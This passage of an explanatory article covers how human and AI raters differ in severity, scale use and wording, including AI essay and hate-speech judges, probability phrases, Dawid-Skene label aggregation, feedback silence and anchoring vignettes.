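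In a larger set of 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of capability. More capable models tended to rate text as less hateful, which may bring their ratings closer to people's. But the correlation leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in severity unexplained, and models from the same company could differ widely. Four companies made 25 of the 33 models, so the models are far from independent cases. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest several causes, including better judgement and changes in how companies train their models.

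In essay marking, the differences are larger. *LLM Judges as Raters* had 12 AI models each score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below them. That 219-point gap corresponds to 2.72 logits, more than the gap between Ana and Ben that lowered the chance of a "yes" from 88 to 50 per cent. The human marks came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so they may not be the right zero point. The gap between the models doesn't depend on the zero point, because they all marked the same essays.

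Someone choosing a judge by its correlation with human marks would not have noticed any of this, because correlation ignores how high a judge's scores are overall. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, with Llama at 0.50 and Sonnet at 0.53.

Trained examiners differ far less in severity than the AI judges. On four sets of American school essays, each marked by two trained examiners, the examiners' average marks differed by at most 1 per cent of the scale, while the AI judges' averages spread over 15 to 33 per cent. Eleven judges will cover a wider range than two examiners, but after allowing for this, the AI judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much.

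### Severity changes with the version and the prompt

*LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of models on the Brazilian essays, each pair an older and a newer model from the same company, and severity changed by more than chance could explain in every pair. Severity seems to be a stable trait in some examiners, but a developer can't rely on measuring it once in an AI model and subtracting the same amount from a newer version's scores.

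| Older model | Newer model | Change in average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The changes follow no consistent direction, even within one family of models. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its average would fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. All the models ran on one commercial platform, so part of a change could come from how the platform served the model, but the school's average would shift either way.

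A small set of anchor essays can reveal such changes. When both versions scored the same 20 essays, a standard statistical test detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably took about 100 essays.

Severity also depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest judge of the Brazilian essays but close to the middle of the group on the American ones. Rewording the marking instructions largely preserved the order of the judges in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. Turning off most of the randomness in the models' answers moved each judge's average by at most 9 points, so randomness explains little of these differences.

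Sachdeva and Boudol found similar sensitivity to the prompt. When they asked the hate speech questions one at a time instead of all together, MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed at −0.49. Reversing the order of the questions lowered most models' hatefulness ratings, though the change was significant only for the four least capable of the nine models. The reversed prompt also lacked an example from the question about dehumanizing language, so the order may not account for the whole change.

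### How AI judges use the scale

Sachdeva and Boudol fitted a scale to the nine models' ratings of 5,990 comments to see how the models used the categories. It put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the thresholds for three questions, about dehumanizing language, violence and genocide, were out of order, so the models were not treating the five answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" as successive steps.

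High agreement between the models had hidden this. On the violence question, Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76. If all nine models jump from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" at the same point, they agree perfectly even though the answers in between mean nothing. Alpha was lower on the genocide question, at 0.55, because the models also differed over the verdict.

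The questions may be more at fault than the AI models. When the corpus's creators analysed people's ratings, they had to collapse the answer options for these same three questions into two categories. A comment either calls for genocide or it doesn't, and it's hard to say how "agree" would differ from "strongly agree".

A single severity estimate also hides differences between questions. Relative to their own overall severity, the models were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but mostly less likely to call it dehumanizing, violent or genocidal. One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88 per cent of both people and models called it violent, but 75 per cent of people also called it genocidal, compared with 11 per cent of models. Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that the models interpret the most serious questions more literally and that safety training makes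 them more likely to apply the hate speech label. Severity also varied with the target of the comment, and every model was more likely than expected to rate comments about Muslims as hateful.

The AI essay judges seemed to use a narrower range of the scale than people did. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Much of this narrowing could be due to chance, because the essays with the highest human marks include many that got lucky with their marker, and any second opinion will tend to be lower. To check this, *LLM Judges as Raters* grouped the American essays by one examiner's marks and compared the AI scores with the other's. The narrowing remained in two of the four sets, was absent in the third and was reversed in the fourth.

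### What a severity correction leaves behind

Correcting for a judge's severity reduces error, but by less than the size of the shifts might suggest. Before any correction, the AI judges' scores for the Brazilian essays had a typical error of 191 points. Estimating each judge's shift from ten essays with human marks reduced this to 167, and using 100 essays reduced it to 160. Correcting stretch as well brought it to 154. Some of the remaining error must come from the human marks, but the judges also disagreed about individual essays. These disagreements accounted for 14 per cent of the variance in their scores, compared with 17 per cent from severity.

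The Rasch model fitted these scores poorly. Each judge gave five sub-scores in a single answer, and the sub-scores resembled one another more than the model allows, which is another case of ratings that aren't independent. *LLM Judges as Raters* therefore used the model only to describe the scores, and checked its conclusions about severity against the raw scores.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) analysed ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Eight people and 17 small open-weight models had rated the summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers fitted one many-facet Rasch model to the people's ratings and another to the AI models' ratings. For each summary and criterion, they then measured the average distance between a group's actual ratings and the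 fitted model's predictions. A large distance marks a case that the group finds hard to judge, even after allowing for each rater's severity.

The two groups' estimates of the summaries' quality had a correlation of 0.37. The groups agreed much less on which cases were hard, with a correlation of 0.15, or 0.09 using ranks. When Cong and colleagues compared only the three expert raters with the seven largest AI models, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but the one for hard cases stayed at 0.09. The low correlation for hard cases is probably partly due to noise, since a handful of ratings give only a rough estimate of how hard one case is.

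The differences between criteria are more convincing, because each figure averages over all 1,600 summaries. Cong and colleagues counted a case as hard if it was above its group's median. For consistency, 75 per cent of the judgements were hard for the AI models, compared with 51 per cent for people. For coherence, the figures were 35 per cent for the models and 57 per cent for people. Checking a summary's facts against an article may be difficult for small models, while people may have more varied ideas of what makes a text coherent. The largest of the 17 models had only 14 billion parameters, so stronger judges might not have the same trouble with facts. If a judge does have this trouble, changing the severity or the thresholds won't help, because the errors depend on what is in each summary.

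## Can one person's words be translated into another's?

Severity and thresholds move a rater's labels up or down a scale, so they make sense only for categories that have an order. A lot of feedback uses words that have no order. If Ana calls an essay "promising" and Ben calls it "solid", we can't make the two words comparable by subtracting something from either one. We first need to know what each rater means by their word.

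Phrases such as "likely" and "a good chance" are the easiest to start with, because each stands for a probability and a researcher can ask people what number they mean by it.

### How likely is "likely"?

Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people made over 150,000 judgements about phrases that express probability. Their estimates varied most for "realistic possibility", which officially means a 40 to 50 per cent chance in the UK. Respondents split almost evenly on whether "could happen" or "might happen" was more likely. Americans gave estimates only about 3 per cent higher than British people did for the same phrase, so a separate dictionary for each country would leave nearly all of the disagreement.

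Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. In a Scottish study of avalanche warnings, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean a chance of 50 per cent or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecast users' estimates for the same word ranged from below 10 per cent to 100 per cent. The average forecaster and the average user agreed well, so comparing only the averages would have hidden this variation. One possible explanation is that some forecasters consider even a 10 per cent chance of an avalanche high, so they may take "likely" to mean something closer to "much likelier than usual".

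*Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) concludes from the answers of 881 people that a standard table giving every phrase a number is not feasible for Dutch. People's numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" usually don't add up to 100 per cent, so the phrases aren't mirror images. Meanings also change with the situation, so each situation would need its own table. The study advises people to give a number instead of a phrase, or at least alongside it. This is good advice for new forecasts, but it doesn't help with feedback that people have already written in words.

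### Matching phrases by their meaning

Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, let people keep their own phrases and converted one person's phrases into another's. Conversion significantly reduced errors in all three studies. The same two researchers had set out the method a year earlier in a conference paper, *Inter-personal Communication of Precise and Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (Budescu and Karelitz, 2003), which gives figures for four experiments with 128 students in total.

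Most participants began by choosing 5 to 11 phrases that they used regularly and that together ranged from impossible to certain. They then rated how well each phrase fitted each probability from 0 to 100 per cent, in steps of 10. The ratings for each phrase trace a curve called a membership function, which is 0 where the phrase doesn't fit at all and 1 where it fits perfectly. Finally, everyone looked at a series of partly shaded targets and judged how likely a dart was to hit the shaded part, sometimes in their own phrases and sometimes in numbers.

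To translate a phrase, the researchers looked for the listener's phrase with the most similar curve. They measured similarity in two ways. One is the sum of the gaps between the two curves across all the probabilities, and the other is the distance between their peaks. The two measures can lead to different translations. Suppose Ana says "likely", which isn't on Ben's list, and the curves are as follows, with 0 at every probability not shown.

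| Phrase | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana's "likely" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Ben's "good chance" | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ben's "probable" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

Matching by peaks translates Ana's "likely" as Ben's "good chance", because both curves peak at 70 per cent. But Ben's phrase is much vaguer than hers. Matching whole curves gives his "probable" instead, because the gaps between its curve and Ana's add up to 0.8, compared with 1.6 for "good chance".

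In the experiments, the two rules did about equally well. The table shows how often two people described the same target in exactly the same way.

| Experiment | Own phrases | Converted, whole curves | Converted, peaks | Numbers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 23% | 22% | 29% |
| 2 | 4% | 22% | 19% | 36% |
| 3 | 4% | 35% | 35% | 40% |
| 4 (between languages) | 6% | 34% | 35% | 40% |

The fourth experiment converted phrases between languages, with native speakers of French, German, Spanish, Russian and Turkish. Its first column shows agreement when people translated their own phrases into English. Across the four experiments, matching whole curves closed between 56 and 86 per cent of the gap between people's own phrases and numbers.

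The improvement is probably smaller than it looks, though. If Ana says "likely" and Ben says "probable", the measure counts this as a complete failure, although Ben would have had a fair idea of what she meant. Conversion also limits both answers to Ben's list of phrases, which alone raises agreement. A converter that picked one of his phrases at random would match him 9 per cent of the time if he had 11 phrases, and 20 per cent if he had 5. Compared with that, 22 or 23 per cent is modest, while 35 per cent is still a clear gain.

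If the listener prefers numbers, the converter can output the peak of the speaker's curve. Budescu and Karelitz found that, for 977 phrases from 113 people, this peak typically differed by about 10 percentage points from the number the same person gave for the same targets.

Numbers need some translation as well. Budescu and Karelitz modelled each person's numerical estimates with a personal multiplier:

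log-odds of the reported probability = α × log-odds of the true probability

This correction stretches estimates on the log-odds scale. For half of the participants, α lay between 0.55 and 0.98, so they pulled their estimates towards 50 per cent. Someone with an α of 0.6 would report a 90 per cent chance as about 79 per cent. Dividing the log-odds of that report by 0.6 recovers the original 90 per cent. About a third of the participants needed no such correction.

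A simpler way to convert phrases is to match them by rank, so that the third-strongest phrase on Ana's list becomes the third-strongest on Ben's. This needs only an ordered list from each person. The translations can be inaccurate if the lists cover the range of certainty differently, for example if Ana has three phrases for near-certainty and Ben has only one.

Translation was easier with the dart targets than it would be in practice. Everyone could see how much of a target was shaded, so their answers differed almost entirely because they expressed themselves differently. Budescu and Karelitz contrast this with anti-smoking activists and tobacco lobbyists who read the same new study of second-hand smoke. These groups would disagree about the risk itself, and no translation could reconcile them. A translation learned from the targets could still show each side what the other meant, provided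 that people use "likely" the same way for smoke as for darts. The avalanche forecasters' usage suggests that people don't always use such words the same way across subjects.

### Learning the meanings from the labels alone

To build membership functions, Ana has to rate every phrase on her list. An editor who has only her past labels needs another method. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed one for patients' medical records in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Their method estimates how often each observer makes each kind of error, even when nobody knows the true answer for any patient.

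The model assumes that every item belongs to one of several true classes. Each rater has a table that gives, for each class, how often the rater uses each label. If we knew the classes, we could fill in the tables by counting. If we knew the tables, we could work out the classes with Bayes' theorem. We know neither, so the method starts with a guess and alternates between the two. Software for combining crowd workers' labels still offers it, and the documentation for one such program, Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene*, sets out the steps:

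1. Use the current tables to estimate the probability that each item belongs to each class.
2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate the tables, along with how common each class is.

The program repeats these steps until the estimates settle. Dawid and Skene describe this as a slow but sure way to find the values that make the observed labels most likely.

Suppose Ana and Ben label 100 essays "good" or "poor". The current estimate is that 30 per cent are publishable, and the current tables are as follows.

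| Reviewer | Says "good" if publishable | Says "good" if unpublishable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 60% | 3% |
| Ben | 90% | 60% |

If Ana alone had read an essay and called it "good", the probability that it was publishable would be

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.03) = 90 per cent.

If only Ben had called the essay "good", the same calculation would give a 39 per cent probability that it is publishable. His "good" is mildly encouraging, since it raises the probability from 30 per cent, but the essay is still probably unpublishable. An editor who accepts whatever is probably publishable would therefore accept the essay if only Ana had called it "good", but not if only Ben had.

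In this example both have read every essay, so the first step combines their labels:

| Ana says | Ben says | Number of essays | Probability that each is publishable |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| good | good | 18 | 93% |
| good | poor | 4 | 68% |
| poor | good | 48 | 21% |
| poor | poor | 30 | 4% |

The two middle rows would be identical ties in a vote count, but the model produces opposite conclusions for them because it matters who said "good".

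In the second step, the essays are counted again, with each probability treated as a fraction of an essay. The 18 essays in the first row count as 16.7 publishable ones, and the four rows total 30.8. Ana called 19.4 of those 30.8 "good", so her rate for publishable essays rises from 60 to 63 per cent. She also called 2.6 of the 69.2 unpublishable ones "good", so her rate for those rises from 3 to 4 per cent. Ben's figures change from 90 and 60 per cent to 87 and 57. The next round starts from these new tables.

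Two reviewers are enough to show the arithmetic but too few to trust the result. There are five unknowns, two for each reviewer and one for the share of publishable essays. The four counts in the table must add up to 100, so only three are independent. Many different values for the unknowns would fit those counts equally well, and the answer would depend on the starting guess. With a third reviewer, there are seven unknowns and seven independent counts, which is just enough in principle.

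The standard model also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, given an item's true class. If most reviewers mistake long essays for good ones, the model will label long essays as good because the reviewers agree.

The calculation doesn't use the order of the labels, so it works as well for unordered labels such as "memoir", "criticism" and "reportage". If Ana files most memoirs under "criticism", her table records this, and the model gives some probability to her next piece of "criticism" being a memoir. The model can also use ratings from someone who has the labels backwards, like the GroupLens user who thought 1 was a good score. A rater who always says "poor" for publishable essays and "good" for unpublishable ones is as informative as a perfect rater, as long as enough other people use the words normally.

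This flexibility requires more data. With five classes and five labels, each rater's table contains 20 free numbers, compared with four for personal thresholds. Thresholds are therefore the better choice when the labels form a scale and raters differ only in where they place the cutoffs between labels.

### What silence means

People also give feedback by saying nothing, and they differ in what they mean by it. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied this with people who taught a virtual agent simple behaviours by rewarding or punishing its actions. Many earlier algorithms had treated feedback as a number to maximize, with rewards positive and punishments negative. Loftin and colleagues instead treated it as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer. They point to dog trainers who give a treat for a correct action and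 nothing for a wrong one, so a dog that gets no treat from them can infer that it did something wrong.

In their model, the trainer first decides whether an action was right, and misjudges it with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with a probability that depends on that decision. If we write s(right) for the probability of silence after an action the trainer thinks right, and s(wrong) for one the trainer thinks wrong, then

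P(silence | right action) = (1 − ε) × s(right) + ε × s(wrong)

P(silence | wrong action) = ε × s(right) + (1 − ε) × s(wrong)

The table assumes that trainers misjudge 5 per cent of actions and that, before any feedback, an action is equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Trainer | s(right) | s(wrong) | Probability that the action was right, given silence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mainly rewards | 10% | 90% | 14% |
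| Mainly punishes | 90% | 10% | 86% |
| Does both | 10% | 10% | 50% |

A learner that always ignores silence would be right about the third trainer and would waste information from the other two.

Loftin and colleagues classified 227 training sessions from two online studies by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones. Trainers passed the halfway mark only for right actions in 125 sessions, for both kinds in 93, only for wrong actions in 6, and for neither in 3. If a learner has to guess, it should therefore treat silence as disapproval. This might hold even for some of the 93 sessions where the trainer passed the mark for both. A trainer who responds to 95 per cent of right actions and 55 per cent of wrong ones falls in that group, but is nine times as likely to stay silent after a wrong action as after a right one.

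The researchers built two learning algorithms on this model. SABL takes the trainer's habits as given, while I-SABL infers them during training. I-SABL can do this because explicit feedback helps it interpret silence. If a trainer has already rewarded an action and says nothing when the agent repeats it in the same situation, the agent learns that this trainer sometimes stays silent about right actions. As in Dawid and Skene's method, what the trainer wants and how the trainer expresses it are both unknown, and estimating each helps estimate the other.

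In the user studies, both algorithms could learn with less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as a number. In an earlier paper, Taylor, Littman and other members of the same team reported that interpreting silence correctly can significantly speed up learning. The tasks were simple and both papers are about a decade old, but the basic point doesn't depend on the technology.

The meaning of a trainer's silence can also vary. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey, describes a 2015 experiment in which Cederborg and others told some trainers that the agent would take silence as positive and told others that it would take silence as negative. The instructions changed what the trainers meant by silence, and the agent had to interpret it accordingly to perform well. A designer may therefore be able to set the meaning of silence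 in advance through instructions, which is simpler than inferring it from each person's behaviour.

Inference becomes much harder if people aren't always watching. Suppose the trainer who mainly rewards looks away half of the time. The chance of silence is then 57 per cent after a right action and 93 per cent after a wrong one. The probability that an action followed by silence was right rises from 14 to 38 per cent, so silence is much weaker evidence that the action was wrong.

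Explicit feedback can shift too. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), people recruited online trained a virtual dog over three rounds and rated each move on a slider. They tended to rate the first move of the last round positively if the dog had behaved badly before and negatively if it hadn't, although the positive ratings were only slightly positive on average. Fatigue could explain why trainers often give less feedback as training goes on, but it can't easily explain why one group would praise the same move that another criticized. These trainers seem to have been judging the dog against what they had come to expect. A fixed table of what a trainer says about right and wrong actions would become inaccurate as soon as the dog improved.

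### What users write to AI assistants

People rarely click an AI assistant's dislike button, so a developer has to judge how they felt about most replies from what they wrote next, or from the fact that they wrote nothing.

The developer could ask a language model to label each message as satisfied or dissatisfied. Unless the model sees how that user normally writes, it will interpret the same words the same way for everyone. Suppose two programmers often answer the assistant with "ok". Ana writes it after 40 of the 50 replies she uses and 2 of the 20 she discards. Ben writes it after 5 of the 50 he uses and 12 of the 20 he discards, because he says so when he likes a reply.

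| User | "ok" after replies used | "ok" after replies discarded | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ana | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| Ben | 10% | 60% | 0.17 |
| Both pooled | 45% | 35% | 1.3 |

Ana's "ok" is strong evidence that a reply was useful, while Ben's is almost equally strong evidence that it wasn't. Pooling their messages makes the word look nearly meaningless. A developer who saw only the pooled figures might reasonably ignore "ok" and would lose the information in both users' feedback.

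This example simplifies the problem by assuming that we know which replies each person used. In practice, the evidence is patchy. Someone may copy a piece of code and find an hour later that it doesn't work, or abandon a conversation because the first answer was all they needed. One option is to treat such behaviour as another rater with its own error table, as in Dawid and Skene's model. But an annoyed user may both write a curt message and leave, whatever the quality of the reply, which would break the model's assumption that errors in the signals are independent.

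Most users will also have written too little for a personal table. For a new user, it makes sense to start with the pooled meaning of each phrase and move gradually towards the user's own meaning as evidence accumulates. Grouping similar phrases would help, since few people repeat exactly the same words, but it can remove the differences the developer wants to learn. If "ok", "fine" and "great" all go into one positive category, the developer can no longer distinguish Ben's two ways of responding.

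If users judge assistants as those trainers judged the dog, their wording will also drift as the models improve. Ben might write "great" when an assistant first fixes a bug and "ok" when a better model does the same job a year later. Judging by his messages, the assistant would seem to have got worse. To check for this, a developer could occasionally show users a reply of known quality from an older model and see whether they still describe it the same way.

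Few studies have directly tested personal wording baselines for AI assistants. The experiments on probability phrases used targets that everyone could see, and the experiments on silence used agents with a few possible actions, so we can't infer from either how large the benefit would be in open conversation. A useful test would build each user's table from their earlier messages, then compare how well that table and the pooled one predict which later replies the user kept. It would need separate results for people with short histories, who are the most likely to be interpreted less accurately with a personal table than with the pooled one.

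## Is a generous rater lenient, or did they see better things?

Correcting a rater's scores from their own record alone requires guessing why the record looks as it does. Suppose Ana and Ben each give three essays scores out of 10.

| Reviewer | Scores | Standardized scores |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ana | 4, 5, 6 | −1, 0, 1 |
| Ben | 7, 8, 9 | −1, 0, 1 |

Ben's average is 3 points higher than Ana's. Standardizing erases this difference whether he is lenient, read better essays, or really likes what he reads more. That is right only if he is lenient. If his essays are better, the editor will treat his 8 as equal to Ana's 5, although the essay he scored deserves 3 points more.

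Adding a term for liking to the additive model shows what is missing:

average score = average quality of the items + average liking + shift

We can get only the total on the left from Ben's record. More scores from him would make that total more precise but wouldn't separate its three parts. The spread of his scores is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be wide because he stretches the scale or because the work in his pile varies unusually in quality.

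### When raters choose their own items

On a film site, people mostly rate what they chose to watch. Suppose films' value to a viewer follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and Yan and Zoe report this value exactly, on the same scale. Zoe watches whatever is on. Yan watches a film only if the trailer looks better than average to him, and his impression of a trailer correlates at 0.6 with how much he likes the film. By the selection formula for noisy raters, the films he watches have an average value of 0.6 × φ(0) / 0.5 = 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.88.

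A system that standardizes each user's ratings subtracts 0.48 from each of Yan's and divides the result by 0.88. A film of exactly average value then gets 0 from Zoe and −0.55 from Yan, as if he disliked it. Yan uses the scale just as Zoe does, but the system has shifted and stretched his ratings. The better he gets at choosing films, the more generous he will look. If the correlation were 0.9, his average would be 0.72.

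Selection can distort comparisons even when two people have rated the same films, because they may have watched them for different reasons. Suppose Yan and Zoe have seen the same ten horror films, Yan because he loves horror and Zoe because they happened to be on. Yan's ratings average a star higher. A model that estimates one shift for each user will treat the extra star as generosity and lower his comedy ratings as well.

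### Assigning the items

An editor can assign the essays at random, which requires no extra reading. Ana's and Ben's piles then have the same expected quality, so a gap between their ratings that persists over many essays must come from the reviewers.

The comparison is more precise when both reviewers read the same essays, because the essays' quality cancels out of the gap between the reviewers' averages. Suppose essay quality and rating noise each have a standard deviation of 1 point. If Ana and Ben read separate sets of 25 essays, the gap has a standard error of 0.40 points. If they read the same 25, the standard error falls to 0.28. With separate sets, each would have to read 50 essays to match that.

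Neither design can separate leniency from enthusiasm if Ben's enthusiasm covers everything. If he likes every essay 3 points more than Ana does, the gap will be 3 points whoever assigns the essays. A narrower enthusiasm is easier to spot. If he scores personal essays 3 points higher than she does but scores works of criticism the same, a constant shift can't explain the difference.

Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about things whose true answer doesn't depend on what the rater likes. Political scientists, for example, ask voters to place candidates on a scale, and a candidate's position is the same whoever judges it. Benjamin and colleagues note that models going back to 1977 use such ratings to estimate how far each respondent shifts and stretches the scale. But supporters may see their own candidate as more moderate than opponents do, so the ratings can still reflect more than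 scale use.

### Two groups with nothing in common

Suppose Ana and Cal read essays 1 to 50, while Ben and another reviewer, Dee, read essays 51 to 100. Within each pair, the shared essays show who is stricter. The second pair's scores average 3 points higher. To see why the scores can't explain this gap, choose any number c, add it to the quality of essays 51 to 100, and subtract it from Ben's and Dee's shifts:

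(quality + c) + (shift − c) = quality + shift

Whether the second pair of raters is 3 points more generous or its essays are 3 points better, the predicted scores are the same, so the data fit both claims equally well. This is why the Rasch models in the testing literature need a chain of shared items between raters. If the pairs can also differ in stretch, the data leave two numbers undetermined instead of one, and a link needs at least two shared essays of different quality.

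Without a link, the analyst has to make an assumption, such as that both sets of essays are equally good on average, which is reasonable if the editor assigned the essays at random. The analyst could instead assume that both pairs of reviewers are equally strict on average, which is reasonable if the editor paired the reviewers at random. Neither assumption is safe if Ben and Dee are senior reviewers who read only the shortlist.

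Software may make this choice without reporting it. Many recommender systems pull every user term and every item term slightly towards zero to avoid extreme estimates. If the pull is equally strong for all of them, the system splits the 3-point gap between reviewers and essays in the way that makes the sum of the squared terms smallest. With 2 reviewers and 50 essays on each side, it attributes 50/52 of the gap, or 2.88 points, to the reviewers because there are fewer of them. If the essays really were better, they would lose nearly all of their advantage.

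The remedy is to have Ana and Ben score some of the same essays. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, one shared essay estimates the gap between them with a standard error of 1.41 points, and 20 shared essays reduce this to 0.32. Errors build up when two raters share no essays and are linked only through other raters. A chain of four links, each with 20 shared essays, has a standard error of 0.63.

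Surveys of happiness or pain are an extreme case. Each respondent rates only their own life or pain, which nobody else can rate, so no two respondents rate the same thing. Researchers can compare their ratings only through an anchor, a question whose true answer is the same for everybody. This works only if people perceive the anchor in the same way and each person uses the scale the same way for the anchor and the question of interest. Survey researchers call the second condition response consistency.

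### Stories about other people

*Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) proposes anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate hypothetical people in short stories. Suppose one story describes a man who can walk 200 metres before his knees hurt. Ana rates his mobility 4 out of 10 and her own 5. Ben rates the man 7 and himself 6. Ben rates himself higher than Ana rates herself, but she considers herself more mobile than the man and Ben considers himself less mobile. King and colleagues offer simple ways to recode self-ratings using such comparisons, and a statistical model designed to keep survey costs down.

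*Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias in Europe and the U.S.* (Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, 2009) is a study of older workers that used vignettes. People without a job may describe a health problem as more disabling than workers would, to justify not working. If they also rate the people in the vignettes as more disabled, the difference comes at least partly from how they use the scale. Kapteyn and colleagues found significant evidence of this bias in the United States but not in Europe. Scale use also differed between countries, and the differences were partly related to how generous social insurance was and how well the law protected jobs.

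The economist Angus Deaton objected to the method in *Comment on "Work Disability, Work, and Justification Bias in Europe and the United States"* (2011). Benjamin and colleagues summarize his objection as being that people whose lives differ from the one in the story may be unable to imagine it fully, may feel different amounts of empathy, or may fill in missing details from their own circumstances.

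Suppose Rosa and Tom use the scale identically, and their lives differ only in that Rosa has more money. She rates her life 80 and he rates his 60. A story describes someone with back pain but doesn't mention money. Rosa imagines a person who can pay for good doctors and gives that life 65. Tom imagines one who can't and gives it 45. Both rate their own lives 15 points above the story, so after the correction they appear equally well off, even though the 20-point difference between their lives was real.

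One way to test Deaton's objection is to check whether people give someone in a story the same rating as themselves when both are in the same situation. Another is to compare corrected answers with a physical measurement, as King and colleagues did for eyesight. An earlier paper by Kapteyn and his co-authors, *Vignettes and Self Reports of Work Disability in the U.S. and the Netherlands*, cites their result as support for response consistency. But eyesight is probably one of the easier cases, because a story about it leaves fewer gaps for readers to fill than a story about a whole life.

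### Matching tastes to sounds

Raters can use the same words for different experiences, and research on the senses offers an especially clear example. *Valid across-group comparisons with labeled scales* (Bartoshuk, Duffy and colleagues, 2004) compares the labels on an intensity scale to marks on an elastic ruler, which stretches to fit whatever people are rating. A "very strong" smell of roses is weaker than a "very strong" headache. The ruler also stretches to fit the person. For genetic reasons, "supertasters" perceive the most intense tastes and "nontasters" the weakest, so "very strong" means a more intense taste to a supertaster than to a nontaster.

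*Differences in Our Sensory Worlds* warns that comparing ratings as if everyone used the same scale can shrink, erase or even reverse real differences between groups. Suppose the strongest taste a supertaster knows has an intensity of 80, while a nontaster's strongest is 40, and each rates tastes as a percentage of their own strongest. If a bitter drink has an intensity of 60 to the supertaster and 30 to the nontaster, both rate it 75 per cent. If its intensity to the nontaster is 32 instead, the nontaster rates it 80 per cent and seems to find it more bitter than the supertaster does.

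Bartoshuk and colleagues describe a solution called magnitude matching, in which people compare the strength of tastes with something unrelated, such as the loudness of sounds. Supertasters match the same tastes to louder sounds than nontasters do. The method assumes only that hearing doesn't differ systematically between the two groups, so that individual differences average out within each. It is therefore safer for comparing groups than individuals. If Ana matches a drink to a louder sound than Ben does, she may taste the drink more strongly, or the sound may seem quieter to her.

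Matching every taste to a sound is laborious, so Bartoshuk and colleagues also built a scale with "strongest imaginable sensation of any kind" as its top label. This label isn't tied to taste, where the groups differ. When 100 people rated tastes and tones, the new scale and magnitude matching gave similar results. This supports using the scale to compare groups of tasters, but other groups, such as people who have lived with severe pain, might differ in the strongest sensation they can imagine.

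Standardizing each person's taste ratings would have hidden the genetic difference in perception between supertasters and nontasters. Both groups would have averaged 0, and the difference between them would have looked like a difference in how people use numbers.

### Dark circles and imagined lives

Benjamin and colleagues use both stories and purely visual anchors as calibration questions. In 2022 they surveyed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed the 3,358 who passed their quality checks and answered the demographic questions. Each answered 18 calibration questions on a slider from 0 to 100. In the nine visual questions, they rated how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on the map of a fictional continent. In the other nine, they read a description of a situation in "your" life, such as how well you remember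 things, and rated it. The respondents also rated 33 aspects of their own well-being.

The method plots each respondent's 18 answers against the average answers of the whole sample and fits a straight line:

own answer = intercept + slope × average answer

The slope of the line is the respondent's stretch, and its height gives the shift. Suppose the sample's average answers to three questions are 30, 50 and 70, and Ben answers 50, 60 and 70. His slope is 0.5 and his intercept is 35. If he rates his happiness 70, that corresponds to (70 − 35) / 0.5 = 70 on the common scale, while a rating of 60 corresponds to 50.

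Correcting individuals in this way is risky, even with 18 questions, because the standard error of a respondent's slope averaged 0.27. If Ben's slope were estimated at 0.25 instead of 0.5, with the line still passing through 60 at an average answer of 50, the same happiness rating of 70 would become 90. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct statistics for the whole sample, such as averages, variances and regression coefficients, rather than each person's answer. Errors in individual slopes distort these statistics less.

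Differences in scale use were large. Shifts had a standard deviation of 7.9 points, and 95 per cent of stretches lay between 0.4 and 1.6. Demographics explained only 7 per cent of the variance in shift and 14 per cent in stretch, so adjusting for age, income and education would miss most of the variation.

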